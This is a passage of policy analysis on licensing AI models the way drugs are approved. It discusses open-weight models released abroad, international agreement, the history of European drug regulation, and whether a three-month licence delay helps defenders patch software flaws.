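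Supporters of licensing can answer that the law should cover open-weight models too. Such a law could stop an American company from publishing weights, but not a Chinese one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that agreement between countries matters far more for AI than for medicines. They also point out that European drug regulators, which used to demand less than the FDA, moved towards its standards instead of staying lenient to attract companies. That took decades, however, and lenient approval in Europe did not make a drug immediately available across America, as publishing a model's weights abroad would.

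A three-month delay can also be valuable. While a model that finds software flaws is waiting for its licence, companies could use it to repair their own systems, as the June order was meant to allow. The delay would then prevent damage even if an open model arrived on schedule. But this works only for dangers that somebody can fix within three months, and many organisations take longer than that to install a security update.
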